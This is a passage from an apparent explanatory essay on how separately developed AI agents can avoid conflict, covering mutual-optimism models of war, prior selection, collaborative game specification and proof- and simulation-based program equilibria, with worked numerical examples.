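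This is a good reason for an ideally rational agent to revise its prior, but an actual agent may not be able to do so. Clifton notes that the "beliefs" of a neural network may be a complicated property of the whole system, which the agent may have no means of inspecting or resetting. Evidence about another agent's private information is also often too limited to identify one reasonable prior. If two firms use the same underlying model, their agents may happen to have similar priors, but different instructions could still make those priors diverge. It is therefore better for developers to arrange for their agents to share a prior than to assume that they will.

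### When both sides expect to win

Political scientists have long argued about whether incompatible beliefs can cause wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) considers two states that can divide 100 between them or fight for all of it at a cost of 20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 30 to each, and both prefer any division that gives each more than 30. But if each is certain of victory, which is a case of mutual optimism, each expects war to be worth 80, and no division gives both that much.

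If one side puts its chance of winning at p and the other puts its own at r, they demand at least 100p − 20 and 100r − 20 respectively. An agreement is impossible only when these demands add up to more than 100, that is, when p + r is greater than 1.4. Two states that each expect to win with a probability of 65% have inconsistent beliefs, but each will settle for 45, so they can still agree. The more each side would lose from a conflict, the more they can disagree about their chances of winning and still reach an agreement.

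Fearon considers several sources of such optimism. Leaders may be carried away by nationalism, or analysts may draw different conclusions from the same complicated evidence. Following Harsanyi, he holds that only private information can make fully rational leaders disagree. But private information alone can't explain a war, because both sides could gain by sharing it. The explanation must also include a reason for them to conceal or distort it.

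He illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. Announcing how good its troops were would not have helped, because a weaker Japan would have had the same reason to say so. In July 1914, German leaders similarly dismissed Russia's warnings over Serbia as bluster. AI agents would face the same difficulty unless they could prove what they said, for example by letting the other side inspect their code.

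In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational states if both must choose to fight. They begin with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, each pays a small fee, and the higher number wins 1 while the lower loses 1. A tie pays nothing. If either declines, both get 0.

A naive Alice would play with a 4 or higher, because she would then expect to win more often than lose. However, she should also consider what Bob's agreement tells her:

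1. Even a naive Bob declines with a 3 or lower. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so Alice can at best tie with a 4 and should decline.
2. Bob reasons in the same way, so he agrees only with a 5 or 6. Alice can then at best tie with a 5 and should decline.
3. That leaves only sixes. If both have a 6, they tie and lose the fee, so neither ever plays.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version of this result. They assume that the parties have a common prior, that either can choose to settle instead of fighting, and that both know when a war is about to start. An opponent's willingness to fight is then evidence of its strength, and at least one side should prefer to settle. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore bad news.

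But this argument can fail when the parties have different priors. Suppose a referee now decides ties, and Alice and Bob are each sure, without any special information about her, that she will favour them. If both roll a 6, each expects to win, so both agree to play. Alice learns nothing new from Bob's agreement, because she already knew that he expected the referee to favour him, and she thinks he is wrong. A common prior would rule out this kind of disagreement. Fey and Ramsay also prove that rational agents with different priors behave like agents that share a prior but process information imperfectly. A developer therefore can't rule out this problem by showing that its agent reasons flawlessly from its own prior.

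Slantchev and Tarar reject the claim that mutual optimism is harmless under a common prior. They object that Fey and Ramsay let one side impose a settlement on an opponent that would rather fight. In the patent game, B can't impose a settlement on A. If B thinks there is a 0.3 probability that A's case is strong, the low offer is worth 5.6 to B and the high offer 4, so B makes the low one. When A's case is strong, A refuses and they go to court. Both sides are optimistic in a reasonable sense, since A knows that its case is strong and B thinks that it probably isn't. Yet they have a common prior, and B's estimate of 0.3 may be exactly right.

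Fey and Ramsay answer that B is no longer optimistic once A has refused. B has learned that A's case is strong and would now gladly pay 6, and only the rules of the game prevent a second offer. This seems right, but allowing a second offer creates another problem. If A expects B to raise its offer after a refusal, A has a reason to refuse even with a weak case, and B can no longer tell a weak case from a strong one. Developers can let their agents make one offer or several, but A has an incentive to hide a weak case either way.

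### Why more data may not help

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) describes a case in which agents cannot correct their beliefs about one another, however much they observe each other's behavior. A model of another agent is unidentifiable if some rival model predicts exactly the same observations.

In the ultimatum game, suppose the players divide 1 and a responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair. It may have two reasons to refuse such an offer. It may dislike unfair treatment, which we measure by F, or it may expect a refusal to bring it better offers in future, which we measure by I. It then accepts an unfair offer only if the offer is greater than F + I. The proposer considers two models:

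| | Dislike of unfairness (F) | Expected future gain (I) | Accepts in past games | Accepts in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fairness model** | 0.15 | 0.05 | above 0.20 | above 0.15 |
| **Reputation model** | 0.05 | 0.15 | above 0.20 | above 0.05 |

Both models fit every past game equally well, so after a thousand games the proposer's probabilities for the two models are the same as they were before the first game.

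Now the proposer meets the responder in a game that both know is the last, so only F matters. The responder will accept an offer just above 0.15 under either model, which leaves the proposer with about 0.85. An offer just above 0.05 leaves the proposer with about 0.95, but only if the reputation model is correct. If the proposer assigns that model probability p, it prefers the low offer when 0.95p > 0.85, so p must be above about 0.895. If it makes the low offer and the fairness model is correct, the responder refuses and both get nothing.

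Clifton acknowledges choosing a prior that produces a bad outcome. The proposer also has very little to gain from taking the risk. With p = 0.9, the low offer is worth 0.855 on average and the safe one 0.85, so even a slight aversion to breakdowns would make it choose the safe offer. The example is therefore better evidence that data can fail to correct a mistaken belief than that such mistakes will often be disastrous.

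Data from watching the responder play anonymous one-off games could settle the question by showing whether it accepts offers between 0.05 and 0.15. But a responder that cares about its reputation wants others to think it hates unfairness, so it will try to behave as if it does whenever it suspects someone is watching. Clifton argues that this makes the problem worse for strategic agents than for most other objects of study. There are also more models to consider, because each agent may be reacting to its own model of the other.

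The same ambiguity affects threats. An agent that has always carried out its threats may be unable to do otherwise, or it may be protecting a reputation that will no longer matter in the final encounter. A target that has seen only earlier encounters can't tell which. Clifton suggests choosing the agents' priors carefully and having them weigh all the models that fit the data instead of settling on one. This reduces the risk of overconfidence, but two agents that follow this advice could still start from different priors.

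### Bets between agents with different beliefs

Different beliefs don't always do harm. In the threat game they matter only if they fall on opposite sides of 0.2, and in Fearon's example two states can agree if their estimates add up to at most 1.4. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the widespread claim that "anything can happen" once economists drop the assumption of a common prior.

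Different beliefs can even create gains, because agents can bet on them. Suppose firms A and B jointly own a machine that will earn 10 next year. A thinks there is an 80% chance that demand will be high, and B thinks the chance is 30%. If they split the earnings equally, each gets 5. If they instead agree that A takes all 10 when demand is high and B takes all 10 when it is low, A expects 8 and B expects 7, so each prefers the bet to the equal split.

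Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a machine that acts for two such parties over time. He shows that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must give more priority over time to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. The reason is visible in a single step. Let w be the initial weight of a party's interests, P(s) the probability that it assigns to an outcome s, and u its payoff in that outcome. The machine then maximises the following sum for each outcome:

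w_A × P_A(s) × u_A + w_B × P_B(s) × u_B

With equal initial weights, high demand gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.3, so A gets the money. Low demand gives A 0.2 and B 0.7, so B gets it. If the parties have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and their relative weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) therefore treats the weighted sum of utilities in Harsanyi's second argument for the utilitarian rule as the special case in which everyone's beliefs agree.

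These gains are questionable, because the machine earns 10 in any case and the firms can't both come out ahead. If the true chance of high demand is 50%, each firm averages 5, as with an equal split, but bears much more risk. If it is 80%, B averages only 2. Such bets differ from ordinary trade, where both sides can be better off afterwards because they want different things. An agent that has picked up a strange belief in training could accept a long series of bets that each look favourable to it, and its firm could lose money on most of them.

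The shifting weights make such mistakes harmful to the agent that makes them. If A assigns a probability of 0.8 to what happens and B assigns 0.6, ten times in a row, A's weight relative to B's grows by a factor of about 18, and the machine then does little for B. B accepted this rule when it expected to be the better forecaster, and would now like to withdraw. The arrangement therefore needs a binding commitment as well as different beliefs.

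The dice game provides another reason for caution. If the firms have a common prior and disagree only because each has seen different market research, B should treat A's eagerness to bet as evidence that demand will be high, and A should treat B's eagerness as evidence that it will be low. They will then no longer agree to bet. Agents will keep betting only if they have different priors or fail to draw these conclusions.

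A lawsuit between two optimists is an expensive kind of bet. If A and B are each 80% sure of winning the patent case, they could let an independent expert decide it at a cost of 0.5 each. Each would then expect 7.5, compared with 6 from going to court. Both would prefer the expert even though they still disagree about who is right, provided that each expects the expert to rule as a court would and the loser can't sue afterwards.

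## How could separately built agents come to share a model?

Two firms that want their agents to hold compatible beliefs can arrange this at different stages. Before deployment, they can agree on a rule for turning shared data into probabilities. When the agents meet, they can compare their models of the situation and settle on a joint one. Or they can start playing and learn about each other from what happens.

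### Agreeing on a rule for forming beliefs

In the threat game, B's agent pays if it thinks the chance that A's agent is committed is above 0.2. The threat goes wrong when A's agent misjudges whether that estimate is above 0.2. Averaging the agents' reported figures wouldn't fix this, because B's agent has an incentive to understate its figure and A's agent has an incentive to overstate its own. If B's agent reports 0 and A's reports 1, the average is 0.5 whatever the evidence, and B always pays. Fining inaccurate forecasts afterwards wouldn't help either, because once B has paid, nobody finds out whether A's agent would have carried out the threat.

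Clifton's 2020 post on prior selection suggests a rule that uses only data both agents can see. The developers choose a loss function, a formula for how badly a probability fits the data, and both agents adopt the probability with the lowest loss. Suppose the data are 40 past cases in which a target refused to pay, and the threatener carried out the threat in 6 of them. With squared error, a probability p has a loss of 6(1 − p)² + 34p², which is lowest at p = 6/40 = 0.15. Both agents adopt 0.15, so A's agent knows that B's would refuse, and it makes no threat.

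The firms then have nothing to misreport, but they can still disagree about the rule. If they measure the absolute error instead of its square, the best-fitting probability is 0. If they use only the ten most recent cases, and the threatener followed through in three, the probability is 0.3 and B pays. A firm that expects to make threats would argue for the shorter record. Agreement should therefore be easier before either firm knows whether its agent will make threats or receive them.

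The record may also be misleading because it covers only cases in which the target refused, and targets are more likely to refuse when they suspect a bluff. An agent could also push the figure up by carrying out a few threats that do it little harm before making one that would harm it much more to carry out.

Even a threatener may want a shared rule. Suppose A's agent is committed and thinks there is a one in five chance that B's agent would refuse. Making the threat is then worth 0.6 on average, as in the previous section. Under a shared rule, A gets 2 if the rule gives a figure above 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so A does better with the rule if it thinks the chance of a figure above 0.2 is more than 30%. Clifton proposes using such rules at least in high-stakes encounters. Developers would not have to agree on everything else about how their agents learn.

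### Negotiating a joint model

Besides disagreeing about probabilities, agents may estimate the payoffs differently or have different ideas of which actions are possible. In *Collaborative game specification*, Clifton (2021) proposes that agents first agree on a model of their game and then use it to reach an agreement.

His example is a noisy version of Chicken. Each agent can hold firm or give way, and the worst outcome is for both to hold firm. Each agent sees the payoffs with a small random error and picks the equilibrium that appears to have the highest total payoff. The two equilibria are so evenly matched that the error decides which one looks better. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, each of these four results happens a quarter of the time:

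| | B's estimate favours A | B's estimate favours B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's estimate favours A** | A holds firm, B gives way | both hold firm |
| **A's estimate favours B** | both give way | A gives way, B holds firm |

The agents therefore clash a quarter of the time, even though both follow the utilitarian rule. Collaborative game specification adds a stage before they act:

1. Each agent reports its estimate of the payoffs, possibly with some exaggeration in its own favour.
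2. If the two reports are close enough, the agents average them and play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the combined game. Since they are now using the same numbers, they pick the same equilibrium.
3. If the reports are too far apart, the agents refuse to combine them and go back to their separate estimates.

Refusing to form a joint model when reports are far apart is a problem because such reports usually lead to different equilibria. The agents will then probably either clash or both give way.

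### Why honest agents must sometimes refuse

A simpler example shows why the agents can't always combine their reports. Suppose A is buying goods from B, and they set the price at the average of their agents' estimates of the market price. Each estimate is equally likely to be too low by 1, right, or too high by 1. A deal at the true market price is worth 3.5 to each firm, and each gets 0 if they make no deal.

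If the agents always accept the average, B gains 0.5 for every 1 that its agent adds to its estimate, so they need a limit on how far apart the reports can be. Honest reports never differ by more than 2, so two honest agents would always make a deal with a limit of 2. The table shows B's average payoff under this limit and a stricter one, assuming that A's agent is honest. The percentages show how often the agents make a deal.

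| | Refuse if reports differ by more than 2 | Refuse if reports differ by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's agent is honest** | 3.50 (100%) | 2.72 (78%) |
| **B's agent adds 1** | 3.56 (89%) | 2.67 (67%) |
| **B's agent adds 2** | 3.00 (67%) | 1.50 (33%) |

With the looser limit, B does slightly better by adding 1, because it risks losing the deal only one time in nine. With the stricter limit, honesty is best for B, and by symmetry for A. But two honest agents now fail to make a deal 22% of the time, because an honest mistake can look the same as a lie. Clifton likewise concludes that, under his method, agents that refuse in order to keep each other honest will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

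Complete honesty may not justify the stricter limit it requires. Under the looser limit, there is an equilibrium in which B's agent adds 1 and A's agent is honest. A then averages 2.67, and the two firms together average 6.2, compared with 5.4 when both agents are honest under the stricter limit. The agents must also be bound to refuse suspicious reports, because an agent that has just received one would still do better by accepting it. The calibrated refusal of unfair offers has the same difficulty.

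Clifton's simulation doesn't test how well refusal discourages lying. He ran noisy Chicken 1,000 times and looked for an equilibrium in which each developer chooses how much its agent exaggerates. The agents could exaggerate by at most σ, which measures the size of the errors, and they refused if their reports differed by 8σ or more. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, two honest reports would differ by that much less than once in ten million tries, and even two agents exaggerating as much as possible would almost never trigger a refusal. Clifton says that he found the cutoff by trial and error, and that in practice training would optimise it.

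Honesty can be easier to sustain when agents have better evidence. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) study several senders who observe the same fact imperfectly and can't prove what they say. If the world has enough possible states, then as the senders' errors shrink, some equilibria come as close as desired to revealing the truth. One round of direct messages is enough when each sender usually observes the exact truth. When every observation may be slightly off, Ambrus and Lu obtain similar results with a mediator. These proofs show that nearly honest equilibria exist, but not that separately trained agents would find them.

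All of these checks need at least two agents with evidence about the same fact. The method therefore works better for questions that both sides can study, such as the market price or the likely cost of a conflict. It is less suited to conflicting commitments and to partners whose behaviour has more than one explanation. Only A's agent knows whether it is committed to a threat, so B's agent has no estimate of its own that could expose a lie. A 2021 summary in the Alignment Newsletter by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless presents the method as a response to both problems, among others.

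### Putting it into practice, and what could go wrong

To use collaborative game specification, a developer would need to train an agent to decide what to report, when to accept the other agent's report, and which ways of combining models and which solutions to the combined game to accept. Clifton suggests the agent could learn this by imitating people who bargain this way. He notes that people would find it hard to write down a model of a complicated negotiation, so developers might have to extract one from an agent that already negotiates without an explicit model. They could then use a simulator to find which reports leave the agent better off than its default behaviour.

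Agents using this method still need to agree on fairness, because they have to choose an equilibrium of the joint game. In noisy Chicken, both agents use the utilitarian rule. If one used the egalitarian rule instead, they could agree on every payoff and still insist on different outcomes.

Clifton also lists ways in which the method could make things worse or fall short:

- **The joint model may itself recommend conflict.** Some games have equilibria in which agents fight because they can't reveal their strength or commit to a settlement. In others, agents carry out threats to prove their resolve, or punish a defection that never happened.
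- **The agents may agree on a model that is wrong.** If two nuclear powers underestimate how often their sensors report a launch by mistake, both may put their weapons on a hair trigger because their model says that this is safe.
- **The training may affect how agents behave elsewhere.** An agent that learns to write down a world model and maximise a payoff may start doing so outside negotiations. Clifton wants the method to preserve safety properties that an agent already has, such as a lack of concern for the distant future.
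- **The developers still have to coordinate.** The method needs two agents trained to use it, and there are many equilibria in how they could do so. The formal version also assumes that both developers train their agents on the same range of situations, and that the agents will face that range after deployment.

### Learning from play

If two agents meet often enough, they may not need to agree on anything in advance. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players in an infinitely repeated game who each know their own payoffs and see every move. Each player assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might be using, updates them after every round and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the players eventually predict the course of play accurately and come close to playing an equilibrium, even without a common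 prior or knowledge of each other's payoffs.

They do need a "grain of truth", meaning that each player must give a positive probability to the strategies the others are really using. A small probability is enough. Suppose A's agent gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the fixed program that B's agent follows. Whenever B's agent makes a move that A's agent thought was no more than 50% likely, A's agent at least doubles the probability it gives to that program. That can happen at most nine times, because a tenth doubling would take the probability above 1.

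Without a grain of truth, more data may not help. If B's agent cooperates every second month, but A's agent considers only partners that cooperate with a fixed probability, A's estimate of that probability settles near 50%. It stays there even though B's next move is completely predictable.

Even with a grain of truth, the agents may learn to play a bad equilibrium. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose each agent believes there is a 95% chance that its partner always defects and a 5% chance that it plays grim trigger. If next month's payoffs count nine tenths as much as this month's, cooperation is worth trying only if the chance of grim trigger is above 1/17, or about 6%. Both agents therefore defect every month. Their predictions are right from the start, and each firm gets 1 a month instead of 3.

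### Can agents have a grain of truth?

An infinitely repeated game has more possible strategies than any agent can assign positive probability to, so an agent has to leave some out. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the omitted strategies are likely to be the ones that matter. Roughly, he shows that if players consider a wide range of strategies without favouring a convenient few, the best response to their beliefs often falls outside that range. They have then ruled out a partner that reasons the same way they do.

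A guessing game gives some intuition for this. Two agents, A and B, each choose heads or tails. A wins if they match, and B wins if they don't. A has a list of programs that B might be running. To predict B's move, A has to simulate all of them, which takes more computation than running any one of them. If B works the same way, they can't both be on each other's lists, because each would have to use more computation than the other.

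Foster and Young (2001) reach a similar conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* for games in which each player tries to outguess the other and is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs. When one player acts on a prediction, its move gives the other player new information, which can change the behaviour the first player was trying to predict. In almost every round, at least one player thinks its opponent could well choose an action that the opponent is certain not to choose.

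These results are less discouraging for two firms choosing a data format, because each usually wants the other to predict it correctly. They matter more when an agent gains by hiding its intentions, for example when it bluffs about a threat.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of strategies that avoids the difficulty. The class contains every strategy a computer program can follow, and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class itself. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could try to make the oracle wrong by doing the opposite of what it predicts. In such cases the oracle answers at random, with probabilities that make its answers consistent.

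A grain of truth is still not enough when agents don't know their environment, because they may never try the actions that would correct their beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. They prove that such agents come close to playing an equilibrium, but computers can only approximate the oracle, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one. Experimenting can also end cooperation permanently. If the partner plays grim trigger, an agent that starts by testing the wrong hypothesis may defect once, and the partner will never cooperate again.

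Experiments with language models show how far practice is from this theory. The models in FAIRGAME may have learned to match their partners just by copying each partner's last move, and Yao and colleagues' agents sometimes seemed to lose track of what they had agreed. An agent learning about such partners should allow for mistakes. Suppose it believes there is a 90% chance that its partner is a cooperator that defects by mistake one month in ten, and a 10% chance that its partner always defects. After one defection, the chance that the partner is a cooperator falls to 47%, and after two in a row it falls to 8%. An agent that expected cooperators never to make mistakes would have concluded after the first defection that its partner always defects.

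Learning also takes time, so it is least useful where mistakes do the most harm. Two agents that exchange forecasts every month can recover from a few bad guesses, but an agent that makes a serious threat and misjudges its target may not get another chance.

### Coordinate in advance, or prepare for strangers?

When Clifton published his post on prior selection in 2020, he and Shah disagreed about how to frame the problem. Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the main difficulty is that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. The best action depends heavily on the partner, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria would lead researchers to solutions that work only for ideally rational agents.

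Clifton agreed that agents may not know their partners, but pointed out that developers can coordinate on how their agents form beliefs and choose equilibria, so that the agents do know whom they are dealing with. Shah replied that developers who could coordinate that closely might as well build one agent. Another participant answered that separate agents avoid a single point of failure and keep power from being concentrated in one developer's hands.

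Shah added that it may be enough for one of the two agents to know its partner. The threat game partly supports this, since A's agent avoids a failed threat if it knows whether B's agent would pay. But the same knowledge helps A's agent exploit B.

They also discussed whether two agents can have complete beliefs about each other. If A's agent has beliefs about everything B's agent believes, and B's agent has beliefs about A's, then A's agent must have beliefs about itself. Shah at first thought this meant the two agents couldn't both have complete beliefs. He dropped the point from his summary after Michael Dennis, another commenter, replied that game theorists avoid the problem by having each agent assign probabilities to full descriptions of the world, which include what every agent remembers. This solution also requires some coordination, because the agents still need compatible lists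 of possible worlds.

Which approach works better depends on the game. Suppose A's agent is committed but has no idea whether B's agent would pay or refuse, and gives each a probability of one half. The threat is then worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so A's agent doesn't make it. Accounting for uncertainty about the other agent avoids the conflict here without any agreement between developers. It doesn't help in Bach or Stravinsky. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to pick either format, each does best to pick the one its own firm prefers, and they fail to match.

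Developers also can't agree in advance on every situation their agents might face. One participant in the discussion concluded that both approaches are sometimes necessary. Clifton's post allows for a similar compromise, in which developers agree only on procedures for encounters that could escalate into destructive conflict. The agents would then have to recognise the same encounters as potentially destructive. If A's agent thinks a dispute is serious enough for the agreed procedure and B's agent treats it as routine, they are again using different models.

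## How can reading another agent's rules make cooperation possible?

An agent that can't see how its partner decides has to guess from past behaviour or from a model the two have agreed on. A software agent can instead read its partner's code before acting.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds on an idea that John von Neumann set out in the 1940s, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. In the paper, each player submits a program that receives the other players' code and then picks an action for its owner. A program equilibrium is a set of programs where no player gains by submitting a different one.

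Suppose firms A and B exchange forecasts only once, with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for one that defects alone, whose partner gets 0). If the agents can't read each other's code, both defect.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for this game compares the two files. If the other program is identical to itself, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

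If both firms submit this program, the files match and each firm gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the firms meet only once. B doesn't have to trust A's intentions, because the condition is in the code that acts for A.

The program's weakness is that it compares text and ignores behaviour. If B's developer renames a single variable, both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the example of someone from a different community who writes a slightly different version. Two firms would have to agree on every character of the program, which is hard for developers who work separately.

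### Cooperating after finding a proof

A better program would respond to what the other program does. It could run the other program and copy its move, but if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and neither finishes.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes a solution that Barasz and colleagues published in 2014. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

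It isn't obvious that two such programs will cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. They do, because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It says that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", the system can also prove P itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If there is a proof of P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates. Each will then cooperate, which makes P true.
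3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
5. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that both defect. A proof that they defect would make them defect only if there were no proof that they cooperate. To rule out the existence of both proofs, the system would have to prove that it contains no contradictions, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't do so.

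An opponent can't exploit the program. If the opponent is going to defect, there is no valid proof that it will cooperate, so the program defects too and the opponent gets 1. The most the opponent can get is 3, from mutual cooperation.

The search for a proof could in principle go on forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the method still works if the program considers only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters. In 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed a variant that needs to prove less. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the other program to cooperate.

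In practice, proofs about real agents are hard to find. Cooper and colleagues note that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about what it will do.

### Cooperating after a simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (2018), an earlier paper by Oesterheld, has the program run the other program, but adds a way to keep the two from running each other forever. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how it would act against it, and does the same.

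When two such programs meet, A's may simulate B's, which may simulate A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so they all cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 4 if ε is 0.2 and 99 if ε is 0.01. A small ε therefore makes the programs slow, which matters in models such as *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, where payoffs shrink as programs take longer.

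A large ε makes the program easier to exploit. Suppose A submits it and B looks for the best response. B's program reads the same code in A's simulation as in the real game, so it can't distinguish the two. If each run draws its random numbers independently, B's only relevant choice is the probability q that its program defects.

A's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a simulated move, which is cooperative with probability 1 − q. Its total probability of cooperating is:

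c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − ε)q

B gets 5 or 1 when it defects, and 3 or 0 when it cooperates. Its average payoff is:

q(5c + 1 − c) + (1 − q)(3c) = 3 + (3ε − 1)q − (1 − ε)q²

If B always defects, q is 1 and B gets 1 + 4ε, which is more than 3 only when ε is above one half. Occasional defection can benefit B at lower values of ε. When q is small, q² is much smaller, so B gains whenever 3ε − 1 is positive, that is, when ε is above one third. If ε is at most one third, no value of q gives B more than 3, so cooperation is an equilibrium only up to that limit. The table shows B's average payoff.

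| | B never defects | B defects 1 time in 6 | B defects half the time | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ε = 0.2** | 3 | 2.91 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| **ε = 0.4** | 3 | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| **ε = 0.5** | 3 | 3.07 | 3.13 | 3.00 |

The limit on ε depends on the assumption of independent draws. If B's program used the same random numbers in the simulation and the real game, it would make the same move in both. It could then never defect against a program that had copied its cooperation, and the limit would rise to one half.

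Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against tit for tat, a single defection gains 2 in the current round and loses 3 in the next, so it brings no net gain on average if the chance of another round is at least two thirds. In the chain of simulations, the chance of another round is 1 − ε, so the comparison again shows that ε can be at most one third.

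The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 paper uses a payoff of 4 for defecting against a cooperator, which allows ε to be as high as two thirds. With that payoff, a program gains 1 by defecting whatever the other program does, so occasional defection has no special advantage.

### Can different programs cooperate with one another?

Separate developers are likely to choose different methods, so the table shows how each program treats partners that don't share its design. Barasz and colleagues' cautious version of their proof-based program cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

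| | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in different code | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-based** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **Proof-based** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **Cautious proof-based** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| **Simulation-based** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates with probability ε |

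Oesterheld proves that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with one another. Suppose A's program looks for a proof and B's runs a simulation. If there is a proof that B's program cooperates, A's program finds it and cooperates. B's program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies A's move. A proof that B's program cooperates would therefore lead B's program to cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The simulation-based program sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects, so the cautious version has to be adjusted slightly to accept a high probability of defection instead of certainty.

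This improves on comparing files because two firms no longer need the same code or even the same method. They still need to want the same outcome, which is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Against a program that always cooperates, the cautious version and the copy-based program each get 5, while the plain proof-based and simulation-based programs get 3. A firm that only wants profit would therefore prefer the cautious version to the plain one. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses how to avoid cooperating with unconditional cooperators.

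Simulation becomes harder with more than two agents. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. That is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the simulations can multiply without end.

Simulating one partner at random avoids this, but may not reveal who is to blame for a defection. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game, which we can describe using three firms. B and C each choose between giving every firm 3 and taking 8 for itself. A can do nothing, move 3 from B to C, or move 3 from C to B. If B and C both give and A does nothing, each firm gets 6. If B takes instead, it gets 11. To deter this, C has to take as well and A has to move 3 from B to C, which leaves B with 5. But if A's program simulates only B's and the result is that B takes, A can't tell whether B broke the agreement or is punishing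 C for breaking it.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how deep the simulations can go, and each program can look at the whole history of simulated moves instead of only the last one. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that copy-based programs can.

### Why reading code doesn't settle which agreement to choose

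Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem for programs, much like the one for repeated games. A program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the minimum that the others could hold it to. In such an equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which specifies each player's part in the agreement and how to punish each player for deviating. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs punish that player.

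The theorem covers unfair agreements as well as fair ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program could have B always cooperate and A defect half the time. A then averages 4 and B 1.5, as in the lopsided monthly schedule from the repeated game. If B submits a different program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B does better by accepting the unfair agreement.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If A's program ignores B's code and always defects, B can get at most 1, so it may as well submit the same program.

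When the firms disagree about which agreement is fair, each can end up worse off than if it had given way, even with perfect transparency. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, Bach gives A 4 and B 1, and Stravinsky gives each firm 2. Suppose A's developer submits Tennenholtz's program with Bach as the agreement, and B's developer submits it with Stravinsky. Each program detects that the other is different and starts to punish. A's program limits B's payoff most by picking Bach two thirds of the time, and B's program limits A's payoff most by picking Bach one third of the time. A then averages 1.33 and B 0.67, so each gets less than it would under the other's preferred agreement.

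More robust programs don't remove this problem. With shared random numbers, Cooper and colleagues' programs can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. These include a fair coin toss between Bach and Stravinsky, which Tennenholtz's programs can't reach because they randomise independently, but also many lopsided deals. Reading code makes an agreement enforceable, but the developers still have to choose one, and they can bargain over which.

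### Language models that write programs for each other

Early attempts at code reading were discouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly.

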